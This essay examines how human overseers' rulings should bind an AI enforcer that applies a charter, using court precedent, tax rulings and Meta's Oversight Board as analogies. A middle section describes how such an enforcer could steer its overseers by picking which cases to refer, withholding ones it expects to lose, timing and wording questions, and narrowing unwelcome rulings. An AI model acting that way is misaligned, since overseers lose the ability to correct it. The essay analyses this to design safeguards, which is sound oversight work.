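# Binding Precedent, Case-Only Rulings and Persuasive Guidance When an AI Enforcer Refers Cases to Human Overseers

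## Referred cases and the three effects an answer can have

An AI enforcer is an AI system that applies a written charter and acts on the result. The charter states what the system may do, what it must do and the limits of its power. The system will eventually meet a gap case, which the charter either does not settle or settles in two incompatible ways. It can then refer the case to human overseers (a panel, a court or an assembly) and wait for their ruling. The charter's designer has to decide how that ruling affects later cases like it. The ruling may bind the AI enforcer in every later case it covers, bind it only in the referred case, or guide later decisions without binding them.

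A web search in October 2026 found no AI enforcer of this kind in operation, but some of the parts exist. AI companies already publish long documents on how their models should behave. *Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) points out that no court exists to interpret these documents. It proposes creating one, to which a model could itself flag cases where it is unsure how its rules apply. The proposal is a sketch by advocates, and the model in it serves users rather than policing a community.

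Most of the evidence about referrals therefore comes from human courts and applies to AI enforcers only by analogy. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) argues that the analogy is close, because judges and AI models both apply language to situations that whoever wrote it did not describe, and because precedent constrains judges as training data constrain models. The conparison between precedent and training data is the weak part of this argument. Training data make some outputs more likely, while a precedent gives a judge a duty, which she can knowingly carry out even if she thinks the earlier court was wrong. An AI enforcer that received rulings as written instructions would be more like a judge than a model that had only been trained on them would be. How reliably it would follow those instructions would have to be tested.

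### Why a charter leaves gaps

Gaps usually come from open wording. The standard example is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park, which the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart put forward in a 1957 lecture. The rule plainly forbids a car, but Hart asked about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. As Schauer (2008) summarises the debate in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications and a penumbra of uncertain ones. Fuller (1958), replying in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, held that the language of a rule could never determine any outcome by itself.

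If Hart is right, an AI enforcer can settle the core cases alone and refer the rest to human overseers. On Fuller's view, it needs something besides the text, such as the purpose of the clause, to tell that a case is clear. Any workable system has to lean towards Hart, since an enforcer that found every case doubtful would refer everything. There is still a risk, as Fuller's objection implies, that a case will look settled on the wording when it isn't.

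Clauses can also conflict. A charter might guarantee free departure and also require the AI enforcer to uphold agreements between members and their communities, but the enforcer can't do both when a member who agreed to stay wants to leave.

Cases can also involve facts that nobody foresaw. Hart, quoted by Caputo, attributed this difficulty to "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim". The second is harder to repair. Drafters who never pictured a community that pays for expensive training never had to decide how far the freedom to leave should yield to the community's wish to recover its money, so they had no intention on that question for later study to uncover. Writing a longer document doesn't help much either. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude is 80 pages long by Darmon and Reed's count, and it still relies on phrases such as "overwhelming" evidence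 and "extremely high" stakes without defining a threshold for either.

Some gap cases have no single right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* calls a case legally indeterminate when the opposing arguments are equal in law, or when nobody can rationally rank the competing considerations. The court could then reach more than one outcome without error, and whichever it picks changes the law. Overseers who answer such a referral add to the charter, and whether the addition lasts depends on which of the three designs is in use.

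### One member leaves and another asks

Suppose a charter allows any adult to leave their community "at any time". One community paid for two years of a member's training and demands that she repay the cost before she leaves. She asks the AI enforcer to let her out. The words "at any time" favour her, but the charter does not mention debts, and the community can argue that she is free to leave whenever she repays the cost. The AI enforcer refers the case to the overseers, who answer that she may leave now, and she does.

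A month later a man in the same community, with the same training and the same bill, asks to leave.

If the first ruling is a binding precedent, the AI enforcer need not refer the case again and must let him go, even if it has since concluded that the overseers misread the charter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a legal system could bind its courts to sound rulings only, because a ruling on an indeterminate case gives later courts something new to follow without being a mistake. Common lawyers often assume instead that any duty to follow precedent must cover mistaken rulings, since a correct ruling merely repeats what the law already required and a duty to follow only correct rulings would be empty. In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, even an erroneous ruling does bind until a court with the necessary power removes it.

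Under a case-only ruling, the overseers' decision frees the woman but does not settle any other case. When the man makes his request, the AI enforcer must again apply a clause that does not mention debts. It can refer the question again or, if the charter allows, decide for itself. Either way, he may have to stay until he pays, and two members in the same position would then be treated differently. But if the overseers were wrong about the woman, their mistake affects only her case.

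Under persuasive guidance, the AI enforcer must consider the ruling in the woman's case when the man asks to be released from his debt, and it will ordinarily release him. It may hold him to the debt if it states a reason. The reason can be that the first ruling was wrong, which is never an acceptable reason under binding precedent.

A binding precedent still leaves some room for interpretation, because its reach depends on its holding, the part of the ruling needed for the outcome. If the outcome is "She may leave now", the holding might cover only training costs, any debt to the community, or any condition on departure. A man who owes money for a house benefits only from the two broader readings. Courts have the same difficulty. In one case, a person fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable.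 As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the bottle was a beverage, a consumable and an article for human use, so the reach of the ruling depends on which description counts. The court's reasons usually, but not always, indicate how general the holding is.

Remarks that were not needed to decide the case, which lawyers call obiter dicta, are not binding. If the overseers had added that the community could still pursue the woman for the money after she had gone, the AI enforcer could decide otherwise in a later case.

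Distinguishing means declining to apply an earlier ruling because the new case differs in a way that matters. More exactly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the new facts fall within the earlier holding, but the later court makes a narrower rule for them. The narrower rule must keep every factor in the earlier holding and still support the earlier result on the earlier facts. Suppose the holding is that (i) an adult member who (ii) asks to leave and (iii) owes training costs may leave at once. A third member fits all of this, but (iv) before the course began he signed a promise to stay until he had repaid the costs. The AI enforcer could rule that a member to whom all four factors apply must pay before leaving. This rule keeps the original three factors and, provided the first woman signed no such promise, still lets her leave at once, so it meets both constraints. A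 binding precedent therefore creates a duty either to follow it or to distinguish it.

Overruling removes all of an earlier ruling's binding force. Lower courts cannot overrule higher courts, and a court that may overrule its own decisions must at least think the old one wrong, and usually must find it plainly wrong. An AI enforcer that answers to overseers most resembles a lower court. It may distinguish its overseers' rulings, but only the overseers may overrule them. A cautious designer could also withhold the power to distinguish, but the enforcer would then have to refer more cases.

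### What persuasive guidance demands

Lawyers have long called a ruling that guides without binding a "persuasive authority". Schauer (2008), in *Authority and Authorities*, thinks the phrase contradicts itself. An authority gives a reason to act because of its source, regardless of what it says, as when a parent says "Because I said so". A judge who finds a foreign court's reasoning convincing doesn't need the court's authority, because she has learned something from the reasoning that she could have learned from anyone.

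Schauer instead distinguishes mandatory authorities, which a judge must use, from optional ones, which she may use or ignore. A federal trial judge in the Southern District of New York must follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, the appeals court above her. She may also cite the High Court of Australia or a treatise on evidence, but nobody will fault her for leaving them out. Professional norms still limit her choice of optional authorities, excluding sources such as astrology.

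Persuasive guidance, as defined for an AI enforcer, fits Schauer's point that an authority can be mandatory without being conclusive. The AI enforcer must take the guidance into account, so it does not belong in the optional class, but other reasons can outweigh it. Schauer compares this to ordinary obligations, such as a duty to keep a lunch appointment, which still exists when a relative falls ill but is outweighed by a stronger duty. The AI enforcer would break its duty if it decided the man's request without considering the woman's ruling, but not if it weighed the ruling and explained why it departed from it.

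On Schauer's account, such guidance also has force only if the AI enforcer gives a ruling some weight because the overseers made it. If the enforcer follows earlier rulings only when it finds their reasoning convincing, the overseers have contributed arguments but no authority, and the system would behave the same way if the arguments had come from anyone else. A judge outside the Second Circuit may defer to that court on securities law because she trusts its judgment on the subject more than her own. An AI enforcer could have similar grounds for trusting its overseers on what the people under a charter want from it.

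In practice, an answer's effect can change even if its label doesn't. Schauer describes optional sources that have become nearly compulsory through use. Massachusetts appeals courts, for example, have cited one handbook on evidence more than a thousand times, and a lawyer there would be foolhardy to argue a point of evidence without it. He also doubts that a court can remove a decision's precedential force while still letting others cite it, since the decision may continue to constrain later ones. A case-only ruling that stays in the files an AI enforcer consults could likewise become guidance through use, without anyone deciding that it should.

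### Three questions inside the word "advisory"

A designer who calls the overseers' role "advisory" could mean that the AI enforcer need not obey the answer in the case at hand, that the answer does not govern later cases, or that the overseers answered an abstract question with no case before them. Legal institutions combine these features in different ways, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, uses two of the combinations. Under Article 59 of its Statute, a judgment binds only the parties and only in that particular case. Article 65 lets the court give advisory opinions on any legal question to bodies authorized to ask. According to a Swiss government note, these opinions are not legally binding, though they reflect the current state of international law.

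| | Must it be obeyed in the case at hand? | Does it govern later cases? | Real case or abstract question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary precedent | Yes | Yes, unless a court distinguishes or overrules it | Real case |
| Case-only ruling | Yes | No | Real case |
| ICJ judgment | Yes, by the states that are parties | No | Real case |
| ICJ advisory opinion | No | No, though it carries weight as a statement of the law | Legal question |

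Persuasive guidance has no row of its own because it answers only the second question. The designer still has to settle the first, and should normally require the AI enforcer to follow the answer in the referred case. Otherwise the enforcer could ask whether the woman may leave, be told that she may, weigh that answer and still keep her in.

The last column describes what the overseers received, which does not determine the other two columns. In the example, they ruled on one woman's request. The AI enforcer could instead have asked them, when nobody was trying to leave, whether a community may ever make leaving conditional on repayment. The charter could make their answer binding in every later case or in none.

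## What is sent to the overseers: a real case or an abstract question

US federal courts would hear the woman's request to leave, but not the general question of whether a community may require repayment before letting someone leave, because they do not give advisory opinions. They have followed this rule since the 1790s, and a charter's designer can test each of their reasons for it.

### How the federal bar arose

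In 1792 Congress told the federal circuit courts to decide which injured veterans of the Revolutionary War deserved pensions. The law let the Secretary of War suspend the courts' awards and left Congress free to revise them. Judges in all three circuits protested to President Washington that courts should not issue decisions that the other branches could overturn. The dispute reached the Supreme Court as *Hayburn's Case*, but Congress changed the law before the Court ruled. Later courts still treated the episode as authority. In *Muskrat v. United States* (1911), the Supreme Court drew from it the rule that neither Congress nor the President may give courts duties that are not "properly judicial".

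In 1793 Thomas Jefferson, then Secretary of State, sent the Supreme Court Justices 29 questions about American treaties and neutrality in the war between Britain and France, although there was no lawsuit for them to decide. In a letter to President Washington, Chief Justice John Jay and his colleagues declined to answer because the three branches of government check one another and the Justices sat on a court of last resort. The Constitution also lets the President demand written opinions from the heads of his departments, so he could get advice from them.

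*Muskrat* dealt with an abstract question in the form of a lawsuit. Congress wanted to know whether several laws it had passed on dividing Cherokee lands and funds were constitutional. In 1907 it authorised a test suit with an appeal to the U.S. Supreme Court, and offered in some circumstances to pay the costs from Treasury funds. The Court dismissed the suit. It held that judicial power requires opposing parties with a real dispute, and that a judgment here would not have settled the rights of private parties in actual litigation. Other pending cases raised the same point of law, but this did not change the result. Answering would have meant giving what the Court called "opinions in the nature of advice concerning legislative action".

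The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) restated the bar on deciding hypothetical disputes on 24 August 2026 in Trump v. California. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to compile lists of adult citizens for each state and to propose new postal rules for ballot envelopes, among other things. A group of states sued within days, before the agencies had carried out the order. The Court suspended an injunction the states had won from a lower court. To find that the postal provision harmed the states, a judge would have had to guess whether the Postal Service would propose a rule, how it would weigh the comments, whether it would adopt a final rule, what that rule would say and whether its text would harm them. Article III of the Constitution, which confines federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", forbids "stacking hypothetical on hypothetical". The states could sue over a final rule if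 it harmed them.

The states had argued that they were already spending money to prepare. The majority replied that nobody can create a case by spending money on a speculative threat. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, thought the threat was already concrete enough and that the majority had only postponed the question. Her objection shows a drawback of the bar, since people often need to know a rule before they act. For example, a young man deciding whether to accept two years of paid training would like to know now whether he could leave afterwards without paying the debt.

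The Court does not always apply its own limits consistently. Vladeck's *Hypothetical Jurisdiction in Mullin v. Doe* points out that in June 2026 the Court ruled on a constitutional challenge to the end of protected status for Haitians without first deciding whether it had jurisdiction.

### Which of the reasons apply to a referral

The 1792 judges' demand for finality applies most directly, and a charter meets it by requiring the enforcer to obey the overseers' ruling in the referred case. An abstract question gives the enforcer no case in which to obey, so the answer has practical force only if the charter makes it govern later cases. Otherwise the overseers have helped no member, and the enforcer may decide differently as soon as a member asks to leave.

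The separation of powers is a weaker reason to require a real case here. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024, Justia text), the Supreme Court says the rules on who may sue rest on this one idea. It unanimously turned away doctors who objected to looser controls on an abortion drug that they neither prescribed nor used, and held that some disputes belong to the political process. Overseers don't intrude on anyone when they answer the AI enforcer, because the charter creates them partly for that purpose.

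Jay's point about a court of last resort still applies, though. Suppose the enforcer asks in advance whether it may close a community's gates during an epidemic, and the overseers agree. A member it then confines can complain only to the same overseers, who would have to find fault with their own advice to rule for the member. The enforcer would also have obtained permission before the people affected had any reason to speak.

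The requirement of opposing parties matters more in a referral than in court. A judge hears from two sides, and each has a motive to produce facts that hurt the other. In a referral, the AI enforcer may have gathered all the facts, picked the relevant clause and written the question. When it refers the woman's case, the charter can at least let her and her community correct the enforcer's account. An abstract question has no obvious opponents, so the designer has to appoint some.

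### Whether real facts make better rules

Federal judges also defend the bar by arguing that real facts improve their rulings. The Supreme Court said in 1962 that concreteness "sharpens the presentation of issues", and Felix Frankfurter, who later joined the Court, warned in 1924 that abstract treatment of facts leads to "sterile conclusions". Schauer cites both remarks in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) and argues that a real case often makes the resulting rule worse.

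A rule covers many future cases, so whoever writes it has to picture them. A judge does this with one case in front of her, and Schauer expects her to treat it as typical even when it is unusual. He draws on three findings from psychology:

- People judge how common an event is by how easily an example comes to mind. A hurricane last week makes them overestimate the chance of one in the next ten years.
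- The first figure or example that people meet pulls their later estimates towards it, and warning them about the effect does little to remove it.
- A speaker who stresses some features of a subject leads listeners to judge it by those features. Schauer thinks the case at hand does the same to a judge.

The duty to decide adds to the problem. A judge wants to do right by the people before her, so she may choose whichever rule most directly produces the right result for them.

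One of Schauer's examples is New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), in which a powerful Alabama official had brought a libel suit that threatened the civil rights movement. The Supreme Court responded with a rule that makes it very hard for public officials to win libel cases, and according to Schauer no other country adopted that rule in the next forty years. Another is Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999), in which an expert witness blamed a design or manufacturing defect for the failure of a tyre that was bald and badly repaired. The Court wrote a rule suited to bogus experts, without serious data on how many experts are bogus. Schauer concludes from his examples that real cases frequently distort the rules courts make. He admits that the examples may be unrepresentative, and a handful of chosen cases can't show how often the distortion happens.

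The woman's request could mislead overseers in the same way. If they sympathise with her and rule that any debtor may leave, communities may stop paying for training. That would hurt future applicants, and nobody in the woman's case speaks for them. Overseers would think of them more easily if asked the general question.

But the abstract question would also hide facts that matter, such as whether the woman could ever repay, whether she signed anything, and whether the community charged a fair price. Overseers might picture a college that wants its fees back, when the members who later ask to leave come from a community that inflates the bill to keep them in. Schauer concedes that people who make rules without a case in front of them imagine one, and that the imagined case can distort too. He suspects that a real case distorts more, but he offers this only as a hypothesis and says in a footnote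 that he will not test it himself.

That gap weakens his argument. The experiments he cites show errors in how people estimate frequencies and amounts, but they don't compare rules people wrote with a case in view to rules they wrote without one. Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), finds his account of the risks very persuasive but thinks his overall verdict on the common law may be too severe.

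Another argument for sending real cases is that an AI system will read the ruling. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), a paper on AI alignment, observes that a model interprets a general rule through its own opaque understanding of the words, and proposes using decided cases to fix their meaning. If the overseers answered only that "a community may impose reasonable conditions on departure," the AI enforcer would still have to interpret "reasonable." A ruling that this woman may leave despite this bill would give it at least one definite example of what the overseers mean.

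To limit the damage, Schauer also suggests that a court wait until it has seen many cases of the same type, or decide the first one narrowly, with narrow reasons or none. The woman should not have to wait while the overseers collect examples, so they could rule on her request alone and leave the general rule for later. An AI enforcer could also make the wait for a general rule shorter than it would be in court. If it keeps a record of every case it handles, it can attach to her file a sample of cases involving other members who owe their communities money. The overseers can then check how typical her case is before they write anything that applies to other members.

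### Courts that answer abstract questions

Article III does not govern state courts, and as of 2015 eleven states let their highest courts give advisory opinions in some circumstances: Alabama, Colorado, Delaware, Florida, Maine, Massachusetts, Michigan, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and South Dakota. Kentucky, Minnesota, Missouri and Vermont once allowed the practice but have abandoned it. Few people may request an advisory opinion. Under the Michigan clause that Schauer quotes, only the governor or a house of the legislature can request one, and only about whether legislation is constitutional. An advisory opinion does not decide anyone's case and ordinarily binds nobody. The state practice is therefore good evidence that a court can answer abstract questions for a few officials, but not that the answers would make sound binding rules.

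In Re Judiciary and Navigation Acts (1921), Australia's High Court struck down a law that let it give opinions outside any dispute. The Australian constitution gives federal courts power over a "matter", which the majority read as requiring "some immediate right, duty or liability" for the court to establish. This bar, like the American one, depends on the wording of a constitution, and a charter can be worded differently.

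Nauru's constitution lets the cabinet put constitutional questions to the Supreme Court. In 2004, Chief Justice Barry Connell described as a drawback that the court had to limit itself to the questions the cabinet asked. Its opinion carried legal weight "so far as it goes", but would need interpretation once a particular dispute arose. Overseers who accept abstract questions on the same terms would let the AI enforcer choose the subject of every ruling.

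American courts also combine a case with a question. When a federal court has a real dispute that turns on state law, it can send the legal question to that state's highest court and then apply the answer. Lawyers call this a certified question, and they don't count the reply as an advisory opinion because it affects an actual case. This is probably the best model for an AI enforcer. It would send the woman's file together with the question of whether training costs can delay departure. The overseers could then test their answer against the facts of her case, and the enforcer could apply it the same day.

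### How the AI enforcer can influence the answer

Even when the overseers rule on a real case, the AI enforcer still influences the ruling by choosing which case to refer. Suppose forty members of a community owe it for their training, and the enforcer has come to believe that such debts should delay a member's departure. It refers the case of a surgeon who trained at the community's expense and wants to leave the week she qualifies. The overseers rule that she must pay first. If the ruling binds only her case, the enforcer's choice affects one person, but if the ruling is a binding precedent with a broad holding, it also prevents the other thirty-nine from leaving until they repay, including labourers who would need ten years to do so.

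Persuasive guidance falls somewhere between these results, but the enforcer could follow the rulings it agrees with and find reasons to depart from the others. Binding precedent requires it to follow rulings it dislikes too, which gives it a motive not to refer questions on which it expects to lose and to keep deciding those cases itself. Schauer notes that repeat players, litigants who often appear in court, have an incentive to fight rules that disadvantage them. The AI enforcer is a repeat player because it takes part in every case under the charter.

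The AI enforcer could also skew the selection of cases unintentionally. If it refers only the cases it is unsure about, the overseers will never see those where it is confident and wrong. They will also get a poor impression of the charter. Schauer warns that a rule that gives the right result in 99 cases out of 100 can look defective to a court that sees only the remaining case, and that the court may then make a good rule worse by changing it. Overseers who see only gap cases are in the same position.

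The timing of a referral also matters. Overseers who receive a case the month after a community goes bankrupt because its trained members left will be worried about bankruptcy. If the referral comes early, they have only one example to reason from. If it comes late, the enforcer may have held dozens of members to their debts, which would make a contrary ruling awkward. The order of referrals has an effect too, because the overseers may interpret every later case in light of the first. Schauer doubts that any amount of delay fully removes this effect.

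Finally, the enforcer writes the question. "May a community hold a member against her will over money?" and "Must a member pay what she owes before she leaves?" both describe the woman's request accurately, but they invite different answers. The wording matters less after she has gone if the ruling applies only to her case, but in a binding precedent it can become part of the rule. If the overseers answer "no" to the first question, their answer also covers fines, rent and house loans, which they may not have thought about.

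### Safeguards

The most direct remedy is to let someone other than the AI enforcer address the overseers. The woman and her community should each be able to submit facts and propose their own wording of the question. Because a binding ruling would also apply to people who are not yet involved, the charter should require an appointed advocate for them. That advocate could tell the overseers about the labourers when the enforcer refers the surgeon's case. An abstract question needs appointed advocates on both sides. These steps take time and money, so a designer might require all of them only where the ruling will bind later cases.

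The overseers also need the power to reword or decline a question. Canada's Supreme Court can refuse questions that are too vague to answer, and India's need not answer every question the President refers to it. Declining an abstract question usually does little harm, since nobody is waiting for a decision. If the overseers decline the woman's case, however, she remains where she is, so the charter has to state what happens to her in the meantime. If the default is that she may leave, a refusal to answer could not keep her in.

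If affected people can refer cases, the overseers can hear questions that the enforcer never sends. A member who disagrees with the enforcer's decision in her own case could take it to the overseers. To keep the numbers manageable, the charter could borrow the American requirement of a personal stake and turn away people who merely disapprove of how the enforcer treats others. It should probably be more generous than the federal courts towards people who have a decision to make, such as the young man considering the training, who has no dispute yet but is about to commit two years of his life.

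Even then, some members won't know that they have a complaint, or won't dare to bring one. The overseers can reach their cases through random audit, by drawing a sample of the cases that the enforcer decided without a referral and deciding them afresh. If the enforcer wrongly decides a share *p* of those cases, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a sample of 300, that chance is about 95 per cent if one decision in a hundred is wrong, but only about 26 per cent if one in a thousand is. A charter should therefore not rely on audit to find rare mistakes, however serious.

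The calculation also assumes that the overseers recognise errors, which they may not do if the enforcer wrote the only account of the case. Someone other than the enforcer should therefore draw the sample, and for at least some of the cases the overseers should speak to the people involved before reading the enforcer's file.

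## Answers that bind only the referred case

Complaints and audits can bring the overseers cases that the AI enforcer would never have referred. A case-only ruling lets them decide a case without making a rule for people they haven't heard from, but the charter still has to specify the scope of each order and what happens when the same problem recurs.

### From the order to the next identical case

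The answer is an order about a named person: the woman may leave today, and her community may not hold her over the training debt. The AI enforcer must carry out the order even if it disagrees. The order takes effect without reasons, but the overseers can add them, which may help the community accept the result.

The case then closes. Lawyers call this res judicata, which means the same parties cannot bring a claim again once a court has decided it. Precedent concerns other people's cases, so a ruling with no force as precedent can still be final between the woman and her community. Without finality, the community could go back to the enforcer the next morning and ask it to stop her at the gate over the same debt.

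The overseers also have to state how far the case extends. Suppose the woman comes back after a year, still owing the money, and wants to leave again. She can go if they ruled that this debt may not delay her, but she needs a new ruling if they decided only on her earlier request. An order that names the people, the debt and the period leaves less room for argument.

If the charter also makes the enforcer refer the case of the man with the same bill, the overseers decide it afresh and may reach the opposite result, since a case-only ruling does not bind them either. Each repeat adds to their workload. If the charter instead lets the enforcer decide repeats itself, the overseers lose much of their control. An enforcer that thinks debts should delay departure could obey the order about the woman and still hold everyone who comes after her, without breaking any duty.

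### Tax rulings and election opinions

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long given answers of this kind. A taxpayer who is unsure how the law treats a planned transaction can pay for a private letter ruling, in which the IRS applies the law to the facts she describes. She can normally rely on the ruling if her description was accurate and she carries out the transaction as described. Other taxpayers can't rely on it, because section 6110(k)(3) of the tax code forbids using or citing such a ruling as precedent unless Treasury regulations provide otherwise. Officials can therefore answer her without working out what the answer would mean for every other taxpayer, and a mistake in her favor costs the government only the tax on one transaction.

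The system can treat competitors unequally. In 1955 the IRS told Remington Rand, which made the Univac computer, that its machines were exempt from an excise tax. IBM, its main rival in large computers, asked for the same ruling. The IRS took more than two years to reply and then refused, so IBM had to pay a tax that its rival did not. In *IBM v. United States* (1965), the Court of Claims held that the IRS had abused its discretion. The court treated one company's ruling as relevant to another company in the same position that had asked for the same ruling. But it did not turn Remington's letter into a precedent, and later courts have read the decision narrowly.

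Letter rulings have also gained some force outside their own cases. Since 1976 the IRS has had to publish them with the names removed, and tax advisers read them to learn how officials think. A taxpayer may not cite a letter written to someone else as precedent, but Treasury regulations list such letters among the authorities that can show she had substantial support for her position. That support can spare her a penalty if the position proves wrong.

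Congress dealt with identical cases differently in election law. Under 52 U.S.C. 30108, a person who plans a specific activity can ask the Federal Election Commission whether it is lawful, and the Commission normally has 60 days to answer. Its opinion protects the person who asked and anyone whose activity is "indistinguishable in all its material aspects". The Commission may not penalise someone who relies on the opinion in good faith. The opinion can only work in people's favour, and the Commission must issue a regulation to set a new general rule.

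A charter could copy this arrangement. If the overseers let the woman leave, the man could rely on her ruling, and the AI enforcer could not hold him. If they made her pay first, he could still ask for his own decision. This would remove the worst inequality without making a harsh ruling binding on others.

The analogy is weaker when protecting one person costs a third party money. The Commission mostly gives up its own power to punish when it extends an opinion to a second person. When the man relies on the woman's ruling to leave, his community loses money without a chance to argue that his case is different. The charter could let the community object within a few days. The designer has still compromised on case-only rulings, because an enforcer that must follow the woman's ruling in the man's case is following a precedent, though a very narrow one that only helps people leave.

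### Whether a court can decide without setting a precedent

According to the judiciary's annual statistics, the federal courts of appeals have for years issued more than 80 per cent of their decisions as non-precedential. Lawyers call these decisions "unpublished", although anyone can read them online. Each gives the parties the result and brief reasons, and later panels of the same court need not follow it.

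In *Anastasoff v. United States* (2000), a panel of the Eighth Circuit held that it was unconstitutional for the court to deny its unpublished decisions force as precedent. Faye Anastasoff's claim for a tax refund had arrived one day late, and she argued that it was enough to have posted it in time. The court had rejected the same argument in 1992, in an unpublished decision that its rules did not treat as precedent. Judge Richard Arnold wrote that the people who drafted Article III understood the "judicial power" to include a duty to follow earlier decisions. He thought a court could overrule a decision if it gave reasons, but could not declare that most of its decisions did not count, because it would then be free to decide like cases differently without explaining itself. Arnold accepted that the courts were overloaded, but he thought the remedy was to appoint more judges or give each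 case the time it needed.

The government paid Anastasoff her refund, and the full court vacated the panel's decision later that year because no dispute remained.

The Ninth Circuit answered Arnold in *Hart v. Massanari* (2001), after a lawyer broke the court's rules by citing an unpublished decision and relied on *Anastasoff* to justify it. Judge Alex Kozinski argued that eighteenth-century judges did not regard precedent as strictly binding and that many of their decisions went unreported, so Article III could not have contained a duty to follow all of them. He added that a judge writing a binding opinion has to set out the facts for readers who don't know the case and choose each phrase with future cases in mind, while an unpublished decision is more like a letter to people who already know the facts. If unpublished decisions bound later panels, he argued, judges would have less time for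 difficult cases, and careless wording would become law.

The constitutional half of this dispute doesn't apply to a charter, because its drafters can give rulings whatever force they like. Kozinski's practical point does apply. He worried about the work of writing rulings, which human overseers would still have to do even though an AI enforcer could easily read ten thousand of them. If the overseers have an hour for the woman's request, they can probably decide whether she should go, but they can't responsibly decide what every indebted member owes to every community.

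Arnold's worry also applies here, especially if the overseers choose each ruling's effect when they give it. They could release a popular member by a case-only order and make an unpopular one pay under a rule that binds everybody. A charter can prevent this by fixing the effect in advance for each type of referral.

American courts have moved some way towards Arnold. Since 2007 a federal rule has required them to let lawyers cite new unpublished decisions. The rule leaves each court to decide how much weight such a decision has, and a panel may find one persuasive. Schauer doubts whether a decision can be citable and yet have no precedential force, and his doubt applies directly to this compromise.

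### Meta's Oversight Board

The closest working parallel to an AI enforcer with human overseers is probably Meta's Oversight Board. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, enforces its content rules largely with automated systems, and the Board's members review a small number of the resulting decisions. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can apply to the Board, and Meta can also refer cases, but the Board chooses which to hear. It took its first cases in October 2020 and issued its first decisions in January 2021.

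Under Meta's 2019 charter for the Board, the company must promptly carry out the Board's decision on the post in question, unless doing so could break the law. Its duty is much weaker for other posts. If Meta identifies "identical content with parallel context" elsewhere on its platform, it must analyse whether applying the decision there is "technically and operationally feasible". The Board itself must treat its earlier decisions as "highly persuasive" when the facts or policies are substantially similar. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* (updated in June 2026) confirms that the recommendations do not bind the company, which has promised only to consider each one and reply publicly within 60 days.

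The Board's past decisions carry more weight with the Board than with Meta, which enforces the rules. Meta also controls how widely a decision applies, because it searches for identical posts and judges whether it can act on them. An AI enforcer with the same power could limit any ruling it disliked to the referred case by citing small differences between that case and others. It would be less justified than Meta in claiming that the search was not feasible, since it would already have a file on every member it had dealt with.

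The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists three kinds of binding decision. Standard decisions follow an in-depth review, summary decisions cover posts on which Meta changed its mind after the Board picked the case, and expedited decisions cover urgent situations. One decision can cover several cases. In 2026, for example, the Board issued one decision on the cases of five users whose posts Meta had removed for slurs they had used about themselves or in a positive sense.

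Even so, Darmon and Reed, who themselves propose rulings that shape all of a model's later behaviour, count fewer than 250 Board cases in five years, against hundreds of billions of moderation decisions. They say the Board "by and large" failed, and blame its narrow orders first. An appeals court also decides few cases, but each of its rulings governs many others, whereas the Board's orders apply only to identical posts. They also blame the Board's position outside the company, so that it could only recommend wider changes, and its part-time membership, which made it slow.

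Meta estimates in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That could still mean up to a hundred million mistakes for every hundred billion pieces, and no panel could correct a noticeable share of them one at a time.

The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, its account of its first five years, rests its claim to influence mainly on the recommendations. It reports that Meta has implemented 75 per cent of the more than 300 it has made. It also gives some measured effects:

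- After the Board argued that a protest slogan usually translated as "death to Khamenei" was political rhetoric in context, Meta allowed it during the Iranian protests. Instagram posts containing the phrase rose by 29 per cent across the same set of pages, groups and accounts.
- Meta relaxed its treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", which had led to more removals than any other single word. Daily posts that used it and had over 50,000 views rose by 19.5 per cent.
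- Meta introduced a new classifier for breast cancer posts. Over 28 days in 2023 it sent 1,000 more of them to human reviewers instead of simply removing them.

The first two figures compare posts before and after a change, so events in the news could explain part of the rise. But the changes affected far more people than the orders that prompted them did.

The implementation figures count different things. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) put the share at 74 per cent of 317 recommendations, including those still in progress and those that Meta described as work it already did. In March 2026 Meta gave a figure of 80 per cent of the 326 it had answered by the end of 2025, which covers both recommendations it had committed to implementing and those it had agreed only to explore. An appendix from Meta lists 30 recommendations on enforcement that it tracked in the second half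 of 2025. Only 7 were complete, while 13 were in progress, 9 were long-term work, and Meta planned no further updates on the last one.

None of these percentages distinguishes a clearer notice to users from a change to a major policy. As one example of implementation, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) credits the Board's guidance with more specific notices to people whose posts Meta removes after a government report. Over a year, the share of people notified rose by 9 per cent on Facebook and 16 per cent on Instagram. The Board also asked Meta to publish regular data on how accurately it enforces its rules on violence and incitement, but Meta has not done so.

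Both organisations also have reasons to present the Board as a success. Meta funds it and, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, will do so for at least two more years. But the Board admits that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like, and that no other platform has joined or copied it. Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results* quotes Jan Penfrat, a Brussels campaigner, who thinks that moderation on Meta's platforms has "rather got worse" since the Board began. Penfrat is judging Meta as a whole, and the Board may have kept moderation from getting even worse.

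Darmon and Reed are right about the Board's binding orders, which are too few and too narrow to change how Meta treats most users. But they underrate its recommendations, which give the Board most of its influence. Although Meta can refuse them, it has to do so in public, and it has accepted many.

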